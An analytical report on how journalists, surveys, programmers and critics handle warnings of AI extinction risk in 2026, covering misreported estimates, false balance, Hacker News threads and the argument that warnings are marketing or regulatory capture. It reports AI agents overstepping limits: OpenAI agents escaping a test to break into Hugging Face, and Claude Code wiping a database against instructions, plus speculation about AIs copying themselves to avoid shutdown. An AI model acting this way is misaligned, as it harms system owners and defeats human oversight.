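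Many shorter accounts blurred these differences. The bullet points above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attribute the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and apply it to "this decade". Only Hubinger had given the number, and he gave it for the ten years to 2036. The body of the article has both details right. Hubinger had written "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" about the number, so whoever wrote the bullet points probably applied the "we" to the number and took the date from Coxon. The date matters because, if the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

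Some headlines abroad went further. TRT Haber's Turkish headline, *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, says the probability of AI being able to kill all humans is over 10%, as if it were a measurement. Only the text of the article names Hubinger. Insider.gr's Greek headline, *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, puts "AI will kill all humans" in quotation marks, but Hubinger wrote "could", and the article itself translates him correctly.

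Some headlines were both brief and accurate. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the accusation to the person who made it. The headline of International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* likewise presents death by 2030 as something AI builders fear. The article also includes a remark that few headlines included. Coxon told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that "Right now there's no risk of extinction" because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree.

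On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". According to Prospect, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton's phrase commits him to very little. Harford quotes what seems to be the same remark, and in his version Hinton adds that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Viewers would have learned more from a follow-up question about how anyone arrives at 10% than from Derbyshire's shock.

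Axios handled this better in one respect, by explaining that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas the public hears it as a safety warning. It compared the effect to Boeing's head of safety giving that figure for the next generation of aircraft. This comparison is fairer than the one in the 2023 talk, because Hubinger works on safety at the company concerned. But Axios also included Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" in a list of earlier extinction estimates, though that phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction.

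### Whether insiders are the right experts

The science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that journalists showed remarkably little interest in what lay behind Coxon's and Hubinger's claims. He thinks they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. He points out that the warnings were years old and argues that the industry has been allowed to define the debate. He objects more to treating extinction as the main question about AI than to the size of the probabilities.

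Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who criticises "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In Bender's view, reporters believe almost anyone from the industry, whether the person promises wonders or predicts doom, and either ignore outside critics or confine them to a "sceptics box". She wants journalists to draw on many more kinds of expertise.

Talking Points Memo quotes a more mixed verdict from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he finds Coxon's first-hand account of dangerous thinking at two leading laboratories plausible. He also says that most insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields in which the disaster would have to happen.

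Josh Marshall, who runs Talking Points Memo, also doubts the numbers and adds that every smaller disaster looks trivial next to extinction. He suggests asking instead what would happen if an AI system seized the Pacific Northwest's electricity grid and locked everyone else out. He also warns fellow critics of the industry against reflexively dismissing the warnings.

The obvious reply to Ball is that the beliefs of people inside these companies are news whether or not they are correct. Axios described the public as asking why anyone is racing towards a technology that its own builders believe could destroy us. That question arises even if the builders are wrong, because it is about their conduct as well as the technology. A newspaper that left out Hubinger's view because it is unproven would be withholding information that voters, investors and customers could reasonably want.

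This reply justifies reporting the belief but does not make the forecast reliable. Hubinger is an excellent source on whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence, but a much weaker one on the probability of extinction within ten years. Coxon can describe what colleagues told him, but he had spent only four months at Anthropic and had not surveyed anyone. Ball's criticism is therefore right about the 10% and less convincing about the rest. Bender's request for other experts is most useful for the steps Marcus mentions, because a biologist or a grid engineer could say much more than an AI researcher about how a particular attack would work and what might stop it.

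### False balance and false consensus

False balance means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence, or nearly every expert, favours one. False consensus, in journalism, means reporting agreement that does not exist. Psychologists use the same term for people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinions. One example of the journalistic kind is Coxon's remark to WIRED, repeated by International Business Times, that "the consensus" was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". He explained that he was quoting colleagues at Anthropic, so this was at most a consensus among some employees of one company.

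Most of the research on false balance concerns climate change. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans contribute to warming and that natural variation alone explains it, long after most climate scientists had accepted the human contribution.

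In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed participants how many experts on a panel took each side of a question, and also showed some of them one comment from each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, even though they had also seen the full count. They were also less able to distinguish questions on which experts agreed from those on which they did not.

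Researchers have also studied the remedy of telling people plainly that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 43 experiments that tested such messages about climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message moved people's estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, but their own belief in the facts by only about an eighth. Večkalov and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for climate change in 27 countries. The message corrected mistaken ideas about how much scientists agree and slightly increased belief and worry, but had no direct effect on support for public action.

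This remedy can't be used for AI extinction risk, because experts have no consensus comparable to the 97%. It would be false to tell the public that experts agree on the danger or that they agree on safety. Consensus messages about AI could be accurate only on narrower points, such as whether AI safety research should have a higher priority. Even there, the 70% of ESPAI respondents who said in 2023 that it should are a large majority rather than a consensus.

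Koehler's result suggests that an editor who pairs Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of AI doom below 0.01%, with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99.9%, may leave readers thinking that most researchers hold one of these positions. But the middle half of the answers in ESPAI's 2024 round lay between 1% and 25%, according to figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That overstates the disagreement, because about three-quarters of the respondents gave a probability of at least 1%, which is a fair amount of agreement that the risk is not negligible.

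Quoting a few more experts helps less than it seems to. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) uses a popular format in which five experts each give an answer. This format presents reasons well but is a poor way to show how opinion divides. If a field were split exactly in half and an editor picked five experts at random, there would be a 37.5% chance of a four-to-one or five-to-nothing split, in which case readers would see a clear majority that does not exist in the field.

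### How the International AI Safety Report words disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by more than 30 governments, separates what experts agree on from what they dispute. The first full edition, published in January 2025, reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control. It also reported that experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was not very likely but would be bad enough to deserve attention.

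The 2026 edition again states that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The edition came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and claims about "current" AI can go out of date quickly. This claim seems to have held up so far, at least in the opinion of the people most likely to dispute it. Coxon and Hubinger both said in September that the danger comes from future systems.

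The 2025 wording avoids both false balance and false consensus, and it explains why someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely might still want to prepare for it. Its weakness is that "some" could mean one expert in twenty or half of them. This vagueness is understandable because every available survey covers a different group, but readers who want to know how common each view is will need another source.

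### Rewriting a headline

An accurate account of a divided field should state who answered the survey, when they answered, and how the organisers found them. It should also give the event and deadline in the question, and enough of the spread of answers to show where the minority stands. If a number is one person's guess, the account should name that person beside it. A headline too short to include all of this can still avoid contradicting it.

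In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The survey appears to be the one Cybernews ran in October. The headline describes its 103 participants as sounding an alarm, although they were answering a questionnaire, and it omits how many they were and that they disagreed.

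Playtech also reports that 48.5% of respondents to the Cybernews survey expected AI to have a very good or fairly good effect on humanity in the long run, while 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The word "alarm" still has some basis, because 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Since 55% wanted to slow or pause development and 48.5% expected a good outcome, at least 3.5% must have given both answers.

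A more accurate headline and opening paragraph could read:

> **More than half of 103 AI researchers would slow or pause the most advanced AI, but nearly half expect AI to be good for humanity**
>
> In an online survey of 103 AI researchers by Cybernews between 1 and 9 October, 39% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and 16% wanted to pause it. Almost two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. 49% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29% expected it to be bad. The respondents may not be typical of the field.

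## What developers, open-source programmers and security researchers think

Programmers use AI at work more than almost anyone, but few of them could take part in ESPAI because they do not publish at research conferences. Large surveys have asked developers whether they trust AI output, but descriptions of what programmers think about whether AI could cause a catastrophe usually rely on online comments or a few individuals' remarks to journalists.

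### Whether developers trust AI's work

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed developers every year since 2011. The 2026 survey ran from June to August. It drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, according to Stack Overflow (2026). *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感*, an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia, gives the main results on trust. Nearly half of respondents said they trust AI when they can check its work, and only 6.6% trust it with important decisions. When judging code or technical answers from AI, 78.7% think it important or very important for the sources to be given.

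ADTmag (2026) reports that 84% of the 49,009 developers surveyed in mid-2025 used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% in 2024. But over the same year, the share who trusted AI's accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to Tech Brew (2025).

The "nearly half" of 2026 is not necessarily a recovery from 33%, because the newer answer is conditional on the developer being able to check the work. A developer who distrusts AI's accuracy could honestly choose it, since that distrust is the reason for checking.

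The sample is large but not random. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that anyone can take part and that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. A programmer who puts every question to an AI model has little reason to visit the site, so the survey probably misses some of the most enthusiastic AI users. The number of responses also fell by 37% between 2025 and 2026, and many respondents skip questions. For example, only 18,876 respondents, or 61%, answered the one about job satisfaction.

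Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, calls developers "a highly skeptical group" and their scepticism a critical safeguard as AI agents become more autonomous, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. He is probably right that developers check things, but his company stands to gain from the worry about sources. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) appears on a page that also advertises the company's data licensing business, which sells "verified" technical knowledge for improving AI models.

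A smaller survey from the same summer found developers split on AI in general, with more positive than negative. The State of Devs survey had 5,463 respondents between 5 July and 5 September. *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »*, on the French site Developpez.com, reports that 49% were positive and 42% negative, but the counts it prints work out at 50% positive, 39% negative and 11% neutral.

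These figures come closer to measuring doubt about assurances, since a developer who distrusts AI's code also distrusts the company that promised it would work. None of them measures doubt about warnings. Unreliable software can make a person more or less worried about catastrophe, as an exchange on the discussion site Hacker News shows. A poster called boh had seen Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, wipe a database after being told not to. boh took this as a sign that AI is "just software" that does nothing until a person uses it. Another poster, codingdave, replied that people keep giving such tools access to live systems, so things can go badly without anyone intending it.

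### How Hacker News works

Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, has run Hacker News since 2007. Users submit links, mostly about technology, and comment on them. They can vote links and comments up, and those with enough points from earlier contributions can also vote comments down. The front page ranks links by votes and age. Anyone past a low threshold can flag a post as unsuitable, and a few paid moderators remove posts, adjust rankings and ask people to calm down. Many posters are programmers or founders of technology companies, but most use pseudonyms, and nobody checks whether those who claim to train AI models for a living really do.

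A thread on the site is weak evidence of what its readers think, let alone programmers in general. Most readers never comment, and those who disagree with an article have more reason to. Suppose 10,000 people read a story about an extinction warning, and 6,000 take the warning seriously while 4,000 think it is nonsense. If 1% of the first group and 3% of the second post one comment each, the thread will have 60 comments from the first group and 120 from the second, so two-thirds of the comments will be dismissive even though most readers took the warning seriously.

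Votes could correct for this, but the site shows a comment's score only to the person who wrote it. Other readers can only roughly judge a comment's popularity from its position on the page, which also depends on how recent it is. Arguments between a few people also take up a lot of space. In a January 2026 thread copied by the site frontpage, two posters wrote seven comments in a row about whether selling AI with inflated promises is a con, eventually discussing Coca-Cola's slogans.

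### Three threads about AI risk

In September 2026, Hacker News users discussed a BBC report on warnings from Anthropic researchers. Some comments were dismissive, in keeping with the site's reputation. One poster was tired of "PR plays" and wanted the laboratories to explain their finances. Another asked whether the BBC would also publish the views of an Anthropic employee who put the chance of extinction at zero.

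Someone answered that the researcher's estimate was in line with the median in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. If the poster meant Evan Hubinger, the comparison is only roughly right, because the survey's medians of 5% and 10% had no time limit and Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years.

Other posters took the danger seriously. One thought a researcher who gave up a chance to earn millions was more credible than a chief executive. The same poster asked those who saw the warning as a publicity stunt whether they would believe any warning, and what a researcher with a real one should do. The dismissive posters mostly did not answer.

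In the thread's most technical argument, a poster asked how an AI confined to data centres could stop people from unplugging it. Others replied that models already run on laptops, that nobody would know when to pull the plug if the system had copied itself, and that people would starve if every data centre shut down. One compared trying to stop an AI to playing chess against Stockfish, a program that beats any human, and someone replied that a person can also smash the computer.

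One commenter thought extinction implausible for now, because governments do not run nuclear weapons from a commercial cloud service. In the same long comment, he or she then described how an AI agent might break into government systems and fake a president's voice to order a strike, but did not know whether soldiers would obey. A large share of the thread is similarly hard to classify as either sceptical or believing.

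The thread in which boh and codingdave disagreed was about why AI companies talk about danger. One poster, firefoxd, wrote, "The Apocalypse sells." Others, including chis and DennisP, thought the fear was sincere. Imnimo suspected that some executives talk about the risk mainly to retain employees who believe in it, but thought Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more of a true believer.

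In the January thread, mossTechnician complained that organisations such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, warn only of an unprovable apocalypse and ignore existing harms. Another poster, iNic, linked to PauseAI's own list of risks, which puts fake images second. mossTechnician conceded that the page disproved the "hyperbole" of the first comment, then found a second PauseAI page, on dangerous capabilities, that left fake images out. Neither persuaded the other, but iNic's link to a primary source corrected a false claim within a few replies.

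Another poster in that thread wrote that "Hn commenters are not representative". That seems right for both the worried and the scornful posters. Someone could pick ten comments from these threads to show either that programmers laugh at extinction or that they fear it.

### What practitioners accept as proof

Programming communities agree more on how to judge a claim than on what to conclude about AI. Open-source developers publish their code so that strangers can read, run and change it, and a project's reputation depends far more on whether its software works than on who wrote it. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, summed up this attitude in 2000: "Talk is cheap. Show me the code." A warning that rests on the speaker's position at a famous laboratory therefore starts at a disadvantage with these programmers.

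Security researchers who find a flaw similarly usually write a proof of concept, a small working attack that shows the flaw is real. Many keep the details secret for a fixed period, often 90 days, so that the software's maker can repair the flaw, then publish them so that everyone can check the claim. A company that announces a dangerous capability and never releases the details is asking researchers to trust a claim they can't check, which their profession tries to avoid.

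People who buy software for a living also distrust vendors because they have heard many promises about products that later failed. According to ITmedia, 17% of respondents to the 2026 Stack Overflow survey gave reliability, performance and stability as their reason for recommending a technology, and only 2% gave AI features.

Programmers also spend much of their time dealing with failures. On Hacker News, com2kid pointed out that computers have never been fully predictable. Memory chips flip bits, and some crash a machine every few weeks. Compilers (the programs that translate code for the processor) occasionally produce faulty instructions. Another poster, Terr_, suggested treating a language model like code running in a stranger's web browser, assuming that it will leak any secret it receives and may send back anything.

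People with this background tend to look for a safeguard before a reason to be afraid, but their engineering experience can lead to either reassurance or worry. The poster dataviz1000 argued that an AI agent needs an easy way to verify its output, and that agents "stop being scary" once a developer understands this. Another poster asked how a verifier could avoid sharing the model's faults. A third, recursive, pointed out that a person can read a short script and see that it will not delete a database, whereas a tool that rewrites its own settings and schedules its own tasks is much harder to predict.

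Security researchers' demand for proof is hard to meet when warnings concern systems that do not exist yet. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity, according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. Security researchers give little weight to a threat without a described route of attack. The same article quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calling the doomsday arguments "sci-fi". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the demand more formally in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show them to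 be wrong.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-source AI. Forbes BiH's *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti* reports that Clément Delangue, who runs the company, called the attack a turning point for cybersecurity but still rejects the idea that AI is heading for human catastrophe. His position is consistent with a demand for working proof, because the break-in showed that AI agents can escape a test and attack a real company, but not that they can kill everyone. He also has a commercial interest, because strict rules on powerful models could hurt a business built on sharing them.

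Guerrero-Saade, Khlaaf and Delangue are prominent, but reporters chose them because they had something quotable to say. Their remarks prove that informed people in security and open source doubt the warnings. They do not show how common the doubt is, so it would be wrong to call either community sceptical on that basis. Some open-source developers refuse to use generative AI at all, but their reasons often concern its quality and how companies sell it, so their refusal does not show what they think of the danger.

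### Laughter and fear inside AI companies

Engineers at AI companies share many of these habits and also see the newest models. In September 2026 the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind and who doubted that AI would develop to the point of causing mass death. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian-language summary of the BBC's report, says some responded to the latest warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the fear was exaggerated because it came without details or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that nothing shows AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

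People who laugh at warnings about human extinction don't always disbelieve them. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and founded an AI safety research company this summer, told the BBC that people joked partly because the idea was old. Nobody at these companies, he said, had suddenly realised the previous week that AI might kill everyone. Someone who has put the chance of extinction at 5% for ten years might well laugh at the sudden panic on television. The sceptics were also concerned about more concrete dangers, such as hackers getting around a model's safety restrictions and the military's growing use of AI.

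Coxon, by contrast, told the BBC that staff at the AI companies are "genuinely frightened" (The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026)). A New York Times report, reprinted as The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, offers better evidence than his account alone, because it draws on a dozen employees across the industry and on messages in an Anthropic chat. One Anthropic employee wrote in the chat about Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying." Six of the dozen said that some workers were urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Nine said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had already met to discuss what to do after the Hugging Face break-in.

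Others spoke under their own names. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects warnings from nine people, including current and former staff of the three companies. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* mentions an open letter from July in which hundreds of AI employees called for a slowdown. A few were unsure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that, hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast".

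The two sets of accounts conflict less than they appear to. The BBC's sceptics had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and Mesazhi does not mention anyone from Anthropic. It describes three sceptics individually, at least two of whom had already left the company they had worked for. Much of the fear in the New York Times report, by contrast, comes from Anthropic's own chat. Opinion could easily differ between companies, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and have attracted people with similar concerns.

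Frightened employees are also more likely to speak up than colleagues who find the subject silly, and those who disagree with their employer's public position may keep quiet, whether they are more worried than the company or less. Hundreds of signatures is a lot, but these companies employ thousands of people. People can also agree that development should slow down without believing that AI will cause extinction.

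Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they tend to be, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. If he is right, worry may grow with knowledge of the models, or the pattern may instead reflect who joined first. Anthropic's early employees chose a small company founded on concern about AI, and many of them will be senior by now. Among researchers in general, ESPAI found that the most experienced were if anything slightly less worried.

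Anthropic or OpenAI could clear up much of this by letting an outside organisation survey all its staff anonymously, using ESPAI's questions, and publish the answers by seniority and type of work. Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Straits Times, so they have little incentive to publish how many of their engineers expect a disaster.

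## Arguments that safety warnings are marketing, self-serving or untestable

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) opens by asking what they had to gain. Some critics say the warnings advertise AI or invite rules that protect the biggest companies. Other objections would apply even if everyone who issued a warning were honest and had nothing to sell: that nobody can test the warnings, that they distract from harms AI already causes, and that AI is only software or too limited to be so dangerous.

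### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) gives his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Suppose a start-up claims that its app can detect depression from the way people type. A critic who writes a book warning about mind-reading apps has accepted the claim without checking it, and readers will believe that the app works.

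LeCun (2023) praised the term as a name for academic and other work that magnifies a new technology's imagined dangers. In 2026 critics often use it for warnings from the industry. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, uses it to mean exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Accusing a company of this is more serious than accusing an outside critic, who may only be gullible in repeating the company's hype.

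Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that safety warnings help to sell AI, whether or not the people who give them intend it. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying. The argument is that AI companies need enormous investment, which investors will provide only for an enormously powerful product. A technology that could end humanity sounds that powerful, and people would expect it to handle routine work such as answering customers' email. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* adds a psychological reason. Studies since the 1940s have found that speakers can persuade people better by admitting the weaknesses of their own case.

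Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin article, also accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger mean what they say. In his account, the danger justifies the company's existence, since people who think AI could kill everyone can tell themselves that someone careful had better build it first. The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, quoted in Gulf News, says the doomsday arguments tempt the leading laboratories because they help to "recruit certain types of folks". In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus also blames people outside the companies. He argues that they gave the companies free publicity and made governments want the technology by announcing that AGI was near.

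The fear is older than today's AI companies, however, so they cannot have invented it to sell chatbots. In 2003, twelve years before OpenAI was founded, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paper-clip factories. In 2016, the median researcher in ESPAI already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. This does not rebut Seymour's version of the argument, because he says the fear came first and helped to justify founding OpenAI.

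Many people who fear that AI could cause extinction have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose OpenAI shares worth millions of dollars when he left the company in 2024. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes more money from AI than almost any other, agreed with President Trump in September that there had been too much alarmism. Nvidia would presumably promote fear of extinction too if it were a dependable way to sell AI.

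The companies' ordinary advertising also suggests that the warnings are not marketing. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. According to Axios (2025), by March 2025 the leading companies had largely stopped warning of danger and were talking about growth and beating China, so they evidently did not need the warnings to raise money. But this change supports the critics in one respect, because it suggests that the companies choose when to talk about danger, and the latest round of warnings came just before a stock-market listing.

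Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. An executive who has said that a product could kill people will find it harder to tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Warnings also invite regulation. In October the speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, asked company representatives how likely the worst case was. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to the Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026), and the council is now considering several new rules for AI.

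Another test of sincerity is what people do with their own money. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, a response to Hinton, the security specialist Lee (2026) asks who is cashing out a retirement account. Nobody seems to be, and Lee concludes that people believe in a better future than they admit. But a 10% risk of extinction still leaves a 90% chance of needing the savings. An American man of 60 already has more than a 10% chance of dying within ten years, and few men that age empty their retirement accounts.

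The marketing argument works best as a reason to give a company's warning less weight. Suppose someone puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, and thinks that a company would issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings are good for business. The estimate after hearing a warning should be

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 13%.

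A company's warning is still evidence of danger, though weak evidence. It would be evidence of safety only if companies warned more often when their systems were safe than when they were dangerous, and none of these critics tries to show that.

Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, would consider this arithmetic irrelevant. He argues that hype is a problem because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, whether or not it describes AI accurately, and he wants people to organise against the industry rather than just learn more about the technology. That may be good political advice, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how dangerous AI is. If the warnings are accurate, concentrated power is an additional worry.

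### Warnings and rules that protect big companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the U.S. Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that big companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind of lobbying that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Within days Ng and LeCun had signed a statement by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which argued that openness makes AI safer.

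Safety rules could have this effect. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $10 million. Rules could also effectively ban open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, by requiring developers to watch for misuse and withdraw a model if necessary. A company can do both if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights.

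The lobbying record only partly fits the theory that AI companies want strict rules to shut out small rivals. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Companies with that motive probably would not have opposed a bill that didn't cover their small rivals. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, was still describing light regulation as something AI companies need, according to Axios.

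OpenAI has since asked for more regulation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* describes a June proposal to require a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and federal law would override state laws on the same risks. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law it had once opposed. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national requirements. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants these requirements to apply to a few well-funded laboratories and not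 to start-ups, small developers or researchers.

On paper, then, OpenAI is asking for a burden that its smaller competitors would escape. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, applies its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Open-source advocates object that a regulator could lower that threshold later. Mowshowitz describes this objection in *AI #179 Part 2* and complains that opponents treat even a bill like this as an attempt to kill open source. He is right that a law can't deal with the catastrophic risks open models might pose if it must leave those models alone whatever happens. But a threshold that an official can move does create uncertainty for a small company deciding what to build.

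On 24 July 2026, while the U.S. government was considering restrictions on open models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter urging it to avoid "premature restrictions". The blog essay *Cui Bono* counts 25 signatories at first and more than 270 two weeks later. They included the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories conceded "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall a model after its release. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

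OpenAI signed within days, which counts against the view that it wants open models banned. But a week before the letter, Dean Ball had written on X about Chinese open-weight models. Ball, who was Tegmark's opponent in the debate on superintelligence, now works on strategy at OpenAI. LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* reports his view that the government need not ban the models. It could instead ask each agency for informal guidance, with little justification, that creates enough legal uncertainty to make regulated companies back away. This is the best evidence for the capture argument in the dispute, but Ball doubts that AI will cause extinction, and his reasons included economic harm as well as security.

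Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against companies that copy American models by training on their outputs, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that these measures favour whoever already owns the computing power. It adds that companies on the other side also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells more chips if many small companies build AI, and Meta's free models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business. Because nearly everyone in this argument would profit from winning it, the proposals have to be judged by their likely effects.

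A weaker version of the capture argument, that the companies may want regulation as long as they help write it, has better support. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that political funds backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are spending heavily on a national framework that would override state rules. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, complained to the Associated Press that the companies want to set their own auditing standards and choose their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from that agency. The complaint is not entirely fair, because OpenAI had asked for CAISI evaluations in June, but OpenAI had also asked that CAISI have no power to stop a release. In late September President Trump signed an agreement that largely lets the companies police themselves.

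Safety claims can also help a company hold off competitors without any law. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the biggest laboratories use safety to present themselves as the most reliable choice for investors and chip suppliers, which leaves less money and computing power for smaller competitors. Rolfes is speculating about motives, but his account would explain why a company might welcome talk of danger and still resist binding rules.

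### Warnings that nobody can test

Critics can demand testable claims without questioning anyone's motives. Heidy Khlaaf says in Scripps News that claims should be falsifiable so that science does not resemble religious argument. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks a law needs a chain of physical evidence behind it. As an example of what is missing, he says an AI that designed a deadly virus would still have to get it made, which requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps.

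Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers such details beside the point. He thinks a superintelligence would find methods people cannot imagine, so it would not need to steal nuclear weapons or follow any other route a critic might block. The charge of untestability is strongest here, because if a cleverer AI can get round any obstacle a biologist names, nothing a biologist knows can count against the prediction.

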